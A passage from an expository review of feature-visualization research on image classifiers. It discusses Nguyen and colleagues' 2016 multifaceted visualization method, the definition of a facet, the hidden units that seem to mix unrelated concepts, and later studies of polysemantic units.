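| 4 | 30 | not given | not given | not given | the centre only |
| 5 | 10 | not given | not given | not given | patches anywhere |

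The image grows by a fifth between the first three phases, but the network takes only 227 by 227 pixels at a time. Each step uses a random patch whose centre lies within a small square at the centre of the image, whereas ordinary jitter takes patches from anywhere in the image. When the image measures 327 by 327 pixels, the central 127 by 127 pixels belong to every possible patch and change at every step, while pixels near the border change rarely or never.

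Meanwhile λ rises, which weakens the smoothing and lets details appear. The step size falls, which makes it harder for a second object to start forming late. The last two phases use only the central 127 by 127 values of the gradient, about 31% of its area. Phase 4 sharpens the object, and phase 5 evens out the sharpness between the centre and the edges. One picture takes 490 gradient steps with 100 rounds of smoothing each, or 49,000 rounds in total.

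Nguyen and colleagues found these numbers by trial and error, and they call the schedule "carefully tuned" in the version of their paper for a 2016 visualization workshop. The schedule considerably reduced the repetition but didn't guarantee that an image would show only one object.

Researchers can use center-biased regularization and the clustering algorithm independently. Adding the five phases of regularization to images that started from average photographs brought no substantial improvement, probably because the averages already had an object in the centre. Being able to omit the regularization is useful for studying facets, because a hidden unit might respond to two things side by side, and a procedure that favours one central object could obscure that, as could the hypothetical penalty on showing a turtle and a diver together.

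### Starting between two photographs

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what happens when a starting image contains two facets. They took two random photographs, A and B, of the same class but from different clusters, and made eight blends of them using (1 − t)·A + t·B, with t between 0 and 1. They then ran activation maximization starting from each photograph and each blend.

For the "ostrich" unit, one photograph showed ostrich heads against a blue sky and the other showed ostriches far away on a grassy plain. Each synthesized image showed only one of these two types of scene. Even the unblended photographs were only a rough guide, since the ascent redrew the birds completely and produced more than one in both cases.

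For the "fishing reel" unit, one photograph showed a fisherman against water and sky, and the other a fish on grass. The first two starting images, including the unblended photograph of the fisherman, led to a close-up of a reel, and the fisherman appeared only from the third image onwards. Nguyen and colleagues could not explain why blending in some of the fish photograph helped to bring out the fisherman. At the other end of the row, the ascent added more fish rather than reels, although it was maximizing the reel unit.

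The third pair was the stuffed pepper and the cut-open one. Their blends also seemed to turn into a whole pepper with inconsistent colours, as the unblended photographs did. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that this may happen because stuffed and whole peppers have too much in common, such as their shiny skin, so the starting image does too little to steer the result towards a stuffed pepper.

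The ostrich result is what one would expect from a max-like unit with separate maxima, but it is weak evidence for one. The published examples cover only three pairs of photographs, all for class units. A large head and a distant flock would also take up the same space in the image, so the image might show only one of them even for a sum-like unit.

The experiment also suggests that the main method can miss a facet. If k-means puts two facets into one cluster, their average is a blend, and the ascent will probably turn it into only one of the two. The picture would then look as if it represented a uniform cluster. The obvious safeguard is to compare the picture with the cluster's photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues showed both for some of their units.

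### Why averages of 15 photographs help

Nguyen and colleagues report that averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200. This comparison is also "data not shown", and they don't define what counted as better. An average of 200 seems too large for class units, since the average bell pepper cluster has only 130 photographs. It would have to include photographs from other clusters or use fewer than planned.

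"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" gives two main explanations for why starting from an average helps. The first is that the blur supplies a general layout of colors, and the ascent fills in the details. The second is that a blurred average resembles real photographs more than noise does, so there may be more realistic images close to it. For the "milk can" unit, for example, center-biased regularization from an ordinary start produced one can without any surroundings. Starting from an average with a blurry brown surface produced a can standing on a table.

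The second explanation is that an average is a stack of 15 translucent photographs, and the ascent recovers one or several of them. The blending experiment seems to support this, since the result usually resembled one of the two originals, though it did not match details such as the number of ostriches. With averages of 15, the ascent often did not follow even the most prominent outlines. For example, the finished cheeseburger and milk can were smaller than the shapes visible in the blurred averages.

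Nguyen and colleagues considered the question open, but their comparison of how many photographs to average seems to favour the layout explanation. If the ascent mainly recovered hidden photographs, a single photograph ought to be the best starting image, because there would be nothing to disentangle. Yet they found that averages of 15 worked better. This argument is harder to rely on because they did not publish the comparison.

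Whatever the reason, the average images improved the colours. Wei and colleagues had addressed the same problem with a penalty that compares each small patch of the image with the most similar patch in a database of real photographs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this worked well for reconstructing photographs from their layer codes, but pictures of class units still had repeated fragments and lacked detail.

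*Feature Visualization* says the method had "limited success" as a way to find facets. The 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, uses the same words about a group of techniques that includes both this method and the masks. The survey's verdict carries some weight because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who developed the method, also wrote the survey. They add that these techniques introduce extra settings and need further investigation.

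The success was limited partly because some fc6 and fc7 units produced nearly the same picture from very different averages. Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a penalty that grew as the image's code in a high layer, such as fc7, moved away from the starting image's code, but preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

Later work suggests that the choice of layer may have been part of the problem. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses the same kind of penalty with a different network, InceptionV1, and starts from a single real photograph. Measuring the distance in pixels prevented any meaningful change, and measuring it in late layers led to distortions. Early layers worked best, because they kept the photograph recognizable while the ascent strengthened the details that excited the unit. This solution would not transfer directly to the 2016 method, because that method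 starts from blurred images, and a penalty in an early layer would tend to keep them blurred.

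## One concept in several appearances: what the method showed

The 2016 method returns k pictures for every unit, however many facets the unit has. Counting them requires a definition of "facet", and Nguyen and colleagues never give a formal one. The definition below fits their usage and is strict enough to test.

A facet of a unit is a group of similar-looking realistic images x whose activation a(x) is at least some threshold τ, where few of the images between this group and other such groups reach τ. A unit is multifaceted if it has at least two facets.

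The number of facets depends on the threshold τ. The invented max-like unit gave 4 for a turtle and 3 for a diver, so it has two facets if τ is 2.5 but only one if τ is 3.5. The number also depends on how one measures similarity, since two photographs that look alike to a person may have quite different layer codes.

### Facets, invariances and subcategories

A unit with activation a is invariant to an image change T if a(T(x)) ≈ a(x) for the images x that excite it. *Curve Detectors*, an article about the network InceptionV1, describes units that respond to curves of a particular orientation whatever their brightness, texture or colour. The photographs that excite such a unit can look very different, but they form a single facet because the intermediate shades excite it too, leaving no gap between them.

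Units in conv1 show how far the two ideas can come apart. Apart from setting negative values to zero, such a unit calculates a(x) = w·x + b, where x is a small patch of n numbers, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Any change to the patch at right angles to w leaves the activation the same, and there are n − 1 independent changes of this kind, so the unit ignores a great deal. Yet it has no separate facets. If two patches x and y both reach the threshold, so does every blend of them, because

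a((1 − t)·x + t·y) = (1 − t)·a(x) + t·a(y) ≥ τ.

A subcategory is a kind of thing within a class, and people can list subcategories without looking at a network. Stuffed peppers are a subcategory of peppers, but the bell pepper unit may have no facet for them, since gradient ascent from an image of a stuffed pepper seemed to produce a whole pepper. A facet can also be a viewpoint or setting that nobody would call a subcategory.

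The definition doesn't require the facets to belong to one concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) distinguish units that respond to unrelated things from what they call "real" multifaceted units, such as a dog-head detector in InceptionV1 that works for any pose. Over three layers, the network detects heads facing left and heads facing right in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Later units then respond to either pathway. A simpler network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Both designs would respond to heads facing either way, but only the one with two pathways treats the directions as separate cases. Olah and colleagues could tell which design the network used because they examined the weights between units, which the 2016 method doesn't do.

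### Peppers, cinemas, restaurants and bow ties

The "bell pepper" unit may fit the definition less well than some of the other published examples. Its pictures show red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. But peppers can also be orange, or partly green and partly red, and these presumably activate the unit too. If they do, the colours form a continuous range and the unit is invariant to colour.

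The "movie theater" unit is a much clearer case of separate facets. Some of its pictures show rows of seats in front of a stage, and others show the building's facade. Hardly any photograph looks like something between the two. Day and night views of the facade are probably not separate facets, since they differ mainly in lighting and views at dusk are intermediate.

For the "restaurant" unit, the pictures show dining rooms by day and at night, and close-ups of plates of food. The gap between the rooms and the plates is less obvious, because a camera could move gradually from the whole room to one plate. But this example is better evidence than the others in one way, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its photographs by activation instead of by label, so the label can't explain why plates of food are among them.

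The "bow tie" pictures show a tie on a white background, on one person, on two people and on cats. If the unit responds only to the tie, it is invariant to the wearer, and the cats appear because the starting image contained them. But a network can use an object's surroundings too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes components of a class's features that match subpopulations of its training photographs, such as eucalyptus or other plants for "koala" and forest for "mountain bike". A photograph of a cat without a tie would help test this, because a unit that responds only to ties should have a low activation on it.

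### Results by layer

Nguyen and colleagues published four pictures for each example unit, with examples from all eight layers. They saw no noticeable differences between a unit's pictures in conv1 and conv2. Slight differences in rotation, pose and colour appear in conv3. In higher layers, the number of objects varies, and eventually so does the type of object or view, for example from a close-up of an ostrich's face to a pair of ostriches in the distance. Convolutional units often show one centred object, while units in the fully connected layers more often show several. The fc6 and fc7 pictures seem to blend different things, and the fc8 pictures show diverse facets of a single class.

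The paper's introduction nevertheless states that "neurons at all levels are multifaceted", citing the same figure, whose caption contradicts this for the first two layers. The caption must be right about conv1, given the calculation above. Its claim about conv2 is only an observation, because a conv2 unit's inputs have already passed through a step that removes negative values, so the unit could in principle have separate facets.

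The broader statement would hold if every invariance counted as a facet. Nguyen and colleagues come close to this definition when they attribute the growing diversity to higher units being more invariant to changes in colour, number, pose and context. But then the conv1 units would be highly multifaceted too, which would cast doubt on the increase from lower to higher layers that they also report in the introduction.

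### Grocery-store pictures that the network labelled as fruit

The network ranked "grocery store" second for two of the eight published pictures synthesized to excite its "grocery store" unit. It ranked "custard apple" (a green tropical fruit) first for one and "fig" first for the other. Nguyen and colleagues found this somewhat surprising.

Part of the explanation is the same as for the hartebeest and the impala: raising one class unit's activation does nothing to hold down the others. Suppose a picture of stacked fruit ends with an activation of 20 for "grocery store" and 21 for "custard apple". The ascent has succeeded if the first number started at 5, but the softmax makes custard apple about 2.7 times as probable, because the ratio of the probabilities is e²¹⁻²⁰. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* recommends maximizing the logarithm of the softmax probability instead.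 Its gradient is

∂a/∂x − Σ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x,

where the sum covers all the classes and sⱼ is the current probability of class j. The subtraction works against anything that also excites a likely rival. It would probably have given a picture that looked more like a shop, but with less of the fruit that makes this facet what it is.

The photographs account for the rest. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the workers who confirmed ImageNet's labels saw only one proposed label for each photograph and didn't know what the other classes were, so a worker can accept "grocery store" for a photograph of a shelf of figs. In a sample of 10,000 validation photographs, Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 with objects from two or more classes. For 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the official label as the main object. Classifiers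 were roughly 10% less accurate on photographs with several objects, but this gap almost disappeared when any object shown counted as a correct answer.

The labels "custard apple" and "fig" show that a picture of a facet may contain nothing specific to the class. They don't show that the method failed, because a facet needs a high activation, not necessarily the highest in the layer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method reveals the "multifaceted nature of images in a class", which describes the photographs more than the unit.

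### From different pictures to a multifaceted unit

The paper's general conclusion about units needs four premises:

1. Starting images from different clusters lead to visibly different pictures.
2. Every finished picture strongly excites the unit.
3. The pictures differ because of what excites the unit, and not because of what went into the search.
4. The published units are typical of their layers.

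Many of the pictures clearly differ from one another, but Nguyen and colleagues judged the differences by eye and set the number of clusters by hand. They call finding the true number of facets an important open question. They published all ten pictures for "bell pepper" and "fishing reel", and several of the fishing reels differ mainly in whether the background is white, dark, blue or green.

The finished images probably excite their units, since the program optimized them to do so. But the paper doesn't report their activations, so we can't tell whether one facet excites a unit nearly as strongly as another or only half as strongly.

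The third premise is the most doubtful. For most of the class units, the program clustered photographs that already had the right label. The method began from the observation that such photographs fall into different types, so the starting images were guaranteed to vary. There is a good argument that a class unit has to be multifaceted if the network is to classify both auditoriums and facades correctly, but this argument relies on the network's accuracy and doesn't need synthesized pictures. The pictures would add something if they showed which types of photograph the unit ignores.

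The starting image can also leave traces in the result. Take a unit with a(x) = w·x + b again. Its gradient is w for every image, so after T steps of size η, without smoothing, the image is

x_T = x₀ + T·η·w.

If a unit is linear, ascents from two different starting images add the same pattern to both, so the finished pictures differ by as much as the starting images did. A unit with a single facet can therefore produce two different pictures. Units in higher layers are not linear, but the colours of the average image can remain wherever the gradient is small, as happened with the brown of the table under the milk can.

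But the ascent can override its starting image. Very different starting images led to nearly the same picture for some fc6 and fc7 units, and the ostrich unit could turn averages of other animals into ostriches. When part of the starting image does remain, it at least doesn't stop the unit from activating. A simple control would be to run the ascent for an unrelated unit from the same averages. Any background that appears in both sets of pictures probably comes from the starting images.

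The units shown may not be typical. According to the captions, Nguyen and colleagues picked the pictures by hand to show the units' multifaceted nature, both for the comparison of layers and for a larger collection of class units. Another figure covers 90 class units but includes only the largest cluster for each, so it can't show how many of them have several facets. This matters little for class units, because the classes themselves are so varied, but the evidence for the trend from conv3 upwards in convolutional units comes from a few chosen examples.

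### Variety in the early layers

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argued that methods like the 2016 one underestimate the variety in lower layers. Their example was the complex cell, a nerve cell in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation regardless of their phase (where the light and dark bands fall). In a realistic simulation of such a cell, every phase produced more than 80% of the maximum activation, but one produced slightly more than the rest. Ordinary activation maximization found that phase from four of six random starts, so a researcher would have concluded that the cell detects one fixed pattern.

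Cadena and colleagues therefore synthesized a batch of images together and maximized

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

P(x) is the probability of an image according to a network that models natural images, and d is the distance between two images' codes in the preceding layer. The last term rewards a larger distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Using the average distance instead would work less well, because half the images could gather at one phase and the other half at the opposite phase. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

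They applied this to VGG-19, a deeper network than CaffeNet. In the layer conv3_1, the smallest distance within a batch grew at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while the activation fell by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so the invariance must have come from training. Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded to a shape in a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the patch, in many sizes and colours.

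These results concern invariances, most of which are not facets as defined here, because a grid can slide sideways continuously without reaching a gap. They are consistent with the lack of noticeable facets in CaffeNet's first two layers. They also suggest why the 2016 method could miss this kind of variety. If 15 patches show the same stripes at evenly spread phases, the light and dark bands cancel and the average is a uniform grey, which gives the ascent no phase to start from.

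### A study with the opposite trend

Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues directly. She found that units in the lower layers of VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19, are more multifaceted than those in higher layers. To measure this, she took the 100 images that activate a unit most and counted how many belong to each ImageNet class. She then divided the flatness of these counts (how evenly they are spread) by their sparsity (how strongly they are concentrated in a few classes).

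The formula as printed scales the flatness by the number of units in the layer. That alone would raise the scores of lower layers, which have fewer units. But Sadeghi's reported scores suggest she used the number of classes instead. In that case, a unit whose 100 images came from 100 different classes would score about 0.65. Her highest score was 0.63, and the mean was 0.53, which corresponds to an even spread over more than fifty classes.

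Sadeghi's measure would rate an edge detector as extremely multifaceted, because edges occur in photographs of everything and the detector's top 100 images may come from nearly 100 classes. Nguyen and colleagues would see only one facet if the patches that excite it look almost identical. The reverse is true of a "movie theater" unit, whose top images may mostly share one label but look very different. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found a similar trend with another measure based on classes. Only 5% of conv3 units were quite selective for particular classes, whereas more than half of conv5 units responded to fewer than 40 classes.

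A more recent measure reverses the trend again. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, took the 50 patches that most excited each unit of a ResNet-50 and clustered them with CLIP, a network that relates images to text. A unit scores high if its clusters are well separated, match class labels and each fit one phrase clearly. Units in the network's last group of layers scored higher than those in the group before it. But the study compared only these two groups, and its check on cluster separation is ineffective because it rotates all the data points together. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the supposedly random data contain the same clusters as the real data.

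| Study | Network | What counts as variety | In higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | CaffeNet | pictures that look different to a person | more |
| Cadena and colleagues | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | very different images with at least 90% of the maximum activation | less phase invariance in VGG-19 |
| Sadeghi | VGG16 | top images from many classes | less |
| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50 | top patches in separate, nameable clusters | more |

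Different definitions are enough to explain the conflict between Sadeghi and Nguyen and colleagues, since both trends could hold in the same network. They explain less of the disagreement with Cadena and colleagues, who also showed that a unit's response can be far more flexible than repeated searches suggest. The network matters too. When Cadena and colleagues repeated their experiment on the early layers of ResNet-50, they found almost no units that ignored phase, although ResNet-50 was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 and classified them about as well. Their findings for VGG-19 therefore don't establish how much variety the 2016 method missed in CaffeNet.

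## Hidden units that respond to unrelated things

Most of these measures describe how varied a unit's images are, but not whether the images are related. Nguyen and colleagues write that units in the hidden layers fc6 and fc7 often seem to be "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts", which, as far as they knew, nobody had reported before.

### Turtles, divers, bells and trucks

Nguyen and colleagues' main example is unit 22 of fc6, whose synthesized picture looks like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 validation photographs that activate it most include turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so they suggest that "something underwater" may be the best description of the unit.

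The supplement to their paper casts doubt on this description. The method sorted the 1,000 photographs that activated the unit most into ten clusters, and the supplement shows a few photographs from four of them. Besides turtles, divers and sharks, the unit responds to bells, human faces and trucks.

Unit 461 of the same layer responds to photocopiers, trucks and dogs, among other things. According to the supplement, its pictures show a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The main text describes what is apparently the same result as "a yellow dog", without mentioning the bathtub.

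Units 159 and 466 of fc7, also shown in the supplement, respond to a variety of concepts too, but each synthesized picture shows a single subject instead of a hybrid. One shows an arch and the other a bird like a quail. Anyone who saw only the bird picture would take that unit for an ordinary bird detector.

These are four of the 8,192 units in the two layers. Nguyen and colleagues say they reached the same conclusion about many others, but they don't say how many they examined or how they chose these four.

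### Different photographs, the same picture

For these hidden units, the 2016 method found clearly different clusters of photographs, but gradient ascent from the clusters' averages kept producing nearly the same image. For unit 22, even averages of human faces or automobiles turned into something like a turtle with goggles, much as every starting point leads to one hybrid for the sum-like unit in the invented example. For unit 461, a white photocopier and a truck both became the yellow dog.

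In fc6 and fc7, nearly all the evidence that units respond to varied things came from the real photographs. If the supplement had shown only the synthesized pictures, unit 22 would have looked like a detector of one strange animal. This is in tension with the paper's case for synthesizing pictures. Nguyen and colleagues argue that clustering the photographs isn't enough, because it doesn't reveal what a unit has learned about a concept.

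Convergence on one picture does not by itself show that a unit mixes concepts. The "ostrich" unit had leopards and lizards among its top 1,000 photographs, and it also turned averages of other animals into ostriches. It probably detects ostriches and responds less strongly to things that resemble them in some respect. Unit 22 is different because the picture at the end of the ascent itself looks like a mixture, and the unit has no label to establish what it is for.

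The picture also contains no bell and no truck. The unit might still add up a separate signal for each kind of object, since an experiment from a few months later suggests that ascent on such a sum doesn't always keep adding objects while there is room. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) adjusted the input of an image-generating network instead of pixels, and tried to excite two class units at once by maximizing a₁(x) + a₂(x). Often one unit dominated. For example, if the "bell pepper" unit was easier to excite than the "candle" unit, the result was a pepper without any candles.

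To get both, they had to subtract a penalty for the difference between the two activations:

a₁(x) + a₂(x) − γ·|a₁(x) − a₂(x)|,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Some of the results were hybrids, such as a brambling (a kind of finch) with the horns of a gazelle. A sum of two signals can therefore produce either a blend or a single winner, depending on how easy each part is to excite. The missing truck doesn't show that trucks are irrelevant to unit 22, and the quail-like bird doesn't show that its unit detects only birds.

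### Fifteen photographs or a thousand

How mixed unit 22's responses look depends on how far down its ranking one goes. The top 15 photographs fit the underwater description, while the bells and trucks come from the top 1,000. The validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so a perfect detector of underwater scenes could fill 1,000 places only if the set contained the equivalent of twenty classes photographed entirely underwater. Other photographs would fill any remaining places, even if they activated the unit only weakly. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the activations of individual photographs. A truck that reached 90% of a turtle's activation would be hard to dismiss, but one that reached 20% might be little more than noise.

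Later work confirms that the cut-off matters. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a manual inspection of 128 randomly chosen units in image classifiers, in which about 85% were judged to respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range of activations. Mu and Andreas had earlier found this for only 31% of units when they considered just the highest activations. A top 2% cut-off falls between these two.

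Looking only at the highest activations can also make a unit seem more selective than it is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe unit 1199 in fc6 of AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so by a common standard it was a butterfly detector. But the test included 1,241 monarch photographs, 72 of which didn't activate the unit at all, and more than 120,000 photographs of all kinds activated it to some degree. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes, which a display of its top 15 photographs would not have suggested.

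### The explanations offered in 2016

Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations, spread over the main text, the captions and the supplement. The first is that the method may be at fault. The clusters may have been impure, and more clusters or a different objective for the gradient ascent might have separated the turtles from the divers, whales and sharks. Averaging a cluster that contains different subjects blends them, which could lead to a picture that mixes them too.

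Impure clusters can't be the whole explanation, though. Averages of faces and of automobiles also led to the turtle with goggles, and those clusters did not need to contain any turtles or divers. Better clustering also would not change the unit, which would still respond to both turtles and divers.

The second explanation is that the units really do respond to unrelated things. A unit in fc6 contributes to the recognition of many classes, and nothing obvious in training restricts it to objects that people would group together. This is plausible, but it explains equally well why such a unit might detect a general property that many classes share.

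The third explanation is that the unit responds to an abstract concept such as "something underwater". This explains the top 15 photographs of unit 22 well but the trucks poorly, unless the trucks excite the unit only weakly.

The fourth possible explanation is that the photographs share a shape, which people overlook because they are thinking about objects. Many of the photographs for unit 22 contain a round outline, at various sizes, that vaguely resembles goggles. A caption suggests an even more general possibility, "curved lines". On this view, the turtle and the truck have something in common, and they seem unrelated only because of the words people use for them. But round outlines are very common, and "curved lines" would fit almost any set of photographs, including many that don't excite the unit. The description therefore explains little unless one can also show that the unit doesn't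 respond when the curves are missing.

The last explanation is that each unit is part of a distributed code, in which many units together represent a concept. If so, looking for the meaning of a single unit may be misguided, just as it would be to look for the meaning of a single letter in a word.

Some of these explanations exclude one another, but the paper is inconsistent about which. The main text states that impure clusters and real amalgams are compatible, which is right, because the first concerns the pictures and the second the unit. The supplement then calls the distributed code a "mutually exclusive" alternative to the others, although a caption in the main text combines it with abstract concepts. The caption makes more sense, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that three units respond to three kinds of photograph as follows:

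| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| turtle | high | high | low |
| truck | high | low | high |
| shark | low | high | high |

No single unit identifies any of the three, but any two units together do, so this is a distributed code. Unit A could be an amalgam of turtles and trucks, but the table would be the same if A detected round outlines, such as shells and wheels, B detected water, and C detected grey surfaces.

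An amalgam and a common feature are conflicting explanations of a unit, because either one property accounts for all of its strong responses or none does. The distinction depends on what counts as a property, since "turtle or truck" also describes every photograph that strongly activates the unit. A useful common feature has to be simpler than a list of the objects, and it has to predict the unit's response to images that were not used to identify it.

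### Heatmaps of what excited the units

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had earlier described, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a fifth-layer channel whose top image patches seemed to have little in common. When they visualized what had excited the channel in each patch, they found an overlooked feature, the grass in the background.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to answer their own question in a similar way, using two techniques on an fc6 unit and an fc7 unit. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had used, sends a unit's activation back towards the pixels through the same filters in reverse, discarding negative values along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the activation among the unit's inputs according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share.

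The deconvolution pictures were too noisy to show which regions were important. This agreed with *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which had found that LRP explained a network's classifications better than deconvolution did.

The LRP heatmaps were clearer but no more decisive. For unit 22, they highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also those of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. Most of these outlines are round, which could be taken as evidence of a common feature rather than an amalgam. However, a heatmap of an object will naturally follow its outline, whatever the unit detects. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps are compatible with an amalgam, a distributed code or a less obvious abstract concept, and that exactly what the unit detects remains unclear.

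Later studies suggest that the test may have been less informative than it seemed. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) applied deconvolution in VGG-16 to a photograph of a tabby cat, and the result hardly changed when they started from a different class unit. They attribute this to the removal of negative values during the backward pass, which, together with max-pooling, makes deconvolution partly reconstruct the photograph. They studied class units, but the same backward steps apply below fc6. Deconvolution applied to a photograph of a bell could therefore show the bell's outline for almost any unit.

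A related doubt applies to some versions of LRP. Each layer's redistribution of relevance is a multiplication by a matrix, so a heatmap is M·r, where r is the relevance at the starting layer and M is the product of all the matrices below it. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that for the most commonly used settings of one popular rule, M approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix has the form u·vᵀ, and

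M·r = u·(vᵀr).

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the heatmap is always the same pattern u, only stronger or weaker, whichever unit one starts from. Nguyen and colleagues don't state which LRP rule they used. Their network has far fewer layers than the ResNet-50 in which the later study observed this effect, so it may not have affected their heatmaps much.

Making heatmaps of the same photographs for several other fc6 units would have been a simple control for both techniques. If the outline of the bell lit up for every unit, it would not be evidence of anything specific to unit 22. Zeiler and Fergus had also used a more direct test, in which they covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and measured how much a channel's activity fell. Covering the wheels of a truck would show whether unit 22's response depends on them, but it would not be enough to establish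 what wheels and goggles have in common for the network. Later researchers have tested for common features by changing images in a more controlled way.

### The same mixtures in another network

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied their image generator to an AlexNet that other researchers had trained to recognize 205 kinds of places, such as bedrooms and forests. Units in the fc6 and fc7 layers of this network, too, appeared to blend different objects. This makes it less likely that the hybrids came from ImageNet's labels or from the averaged starting images, which the new method didn't use. The generator may still have contributed, because it was trained to reconstruct photographs from CaffeNet's fc6 codes.

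Gale and colleagues, including Anh Nguyen, later measured how rarely people recognize a single object in such pictures. They synthesized 100 images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. Five or six people judged each panel.

| Layer of AlexNet | Units tested | Answers of "yes" | Units for which at least 80% answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
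| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| fc8 | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% |

The gap between fc6 and fc8 supports the 2016 contrast between hidden units and class units. But conv5 did almost as badly as fc6, although Nguyen and colleagues had described convolutional units as often showing a single centred object. Odd pictures like those for fc6 may therefore be less specific to fully connected layers than they thought.

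The other 97% of fc6 units are not necessarily amalgams, because volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. A unit that detected goggle-like outlines would count as a failure, just like one that detected turtles, bells and trucks separately. The experiment shows that few fc6 units produce pictures of one recognizable object, which we would expect under either explanation.

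### Who noticed it first

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) write that the 2016 supplement and the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* were perhaps the first to explicitly identify units in convolutional image classifiers that represent several unrelated features. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Neuroscientists had already studied similar behaviour in brain cells under the name "mixed selectivity".

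Odd cases had been reported before the 2016 paper, even in image classifiers. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues described the conv5 channel that responded to dog faces and to a flowered blanket. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune all co-wrote that earlier paper, but it presented the channel as a curiosity. The 2016 paper claimed that such responses are common in a whole part of the network and listed possible reasons.

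Black and colleagues nevertheless make a stronger claim than Nguyen and colleagues do in the supplement. Nguyen and colleagues claim that many fc6 and fc7 units respond to very different types of image. They don't claim that the images are unrelated as the network represents them, and they warn that the clusters of photographs could mislead because the images may share a feature that people haven't noticed. They also don't propose that a network mixes concepts in its units because it has more concepts than units. They deserve credit for identifying the puzzle early, but they didn't show that the units represent unrelated features.

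They did not pursue the claim afterwards either. Their 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, discusses multifaceted units but not amalgams, and recommends studying groups of units because networks can spread a concept over many of them. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits the observation to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units. The review still describes the units cautiously, as responding to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective".

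## Polysemantic units: how the idea got its name and definition

The amalgam units of 2016 looked mixed mainly in photographs, because gradient ascent kept producing the same picture wherever it started. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert tried to get several pictures of one unit by changing the quantity that the ascent maximizes instead. They described the 2016 method as having "limited success" but did not publish a comparison.

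### A reward for different pictures

Their program synthesizes several images at once, maximizing the unit's activation for all of them plus a diversity term that falls as the images become more alike. Pixels are unsuitable for comparing the images, as they were for clustering photographs, so the three researchers borrowed a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of an artwork. The measure depends on which channels of a layer are active together, but not on where in the image this happens.

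Let cᵢ(p) be the activation of channel i at position p. An image's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels,

Gᵢⱼ = Σ cᵢ(p)·cⱼ(p),

where the sum covers all positions. If gₐ is the Gram matrix of image a written out as one long list, the diversity term is

C = − Σ (gₐ·g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖).

The sum covers every pair of different images, counted in both orders. ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and it equals 1 if the lists are proportional.

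Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for stripes and one for spots, and each has three positions:

| Image | Stripes | Spots | Gram matrix as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 5 |

For image A, the first entry of the Gram matrix is 1² + 2² + 0² = 5 and the second is 1·0 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 2. B has the same responses in reverse order, so its Gram matrix is identical and the cosine between the two is 1. For A and C, the cosine is 18/34, or about 0.53. The program's score therefore improves when stripes turn into spots, but not when the stripes move. As a result, the program would mostly fail to reveal a unit's tolerance of position, such as the sliding grids that Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19.

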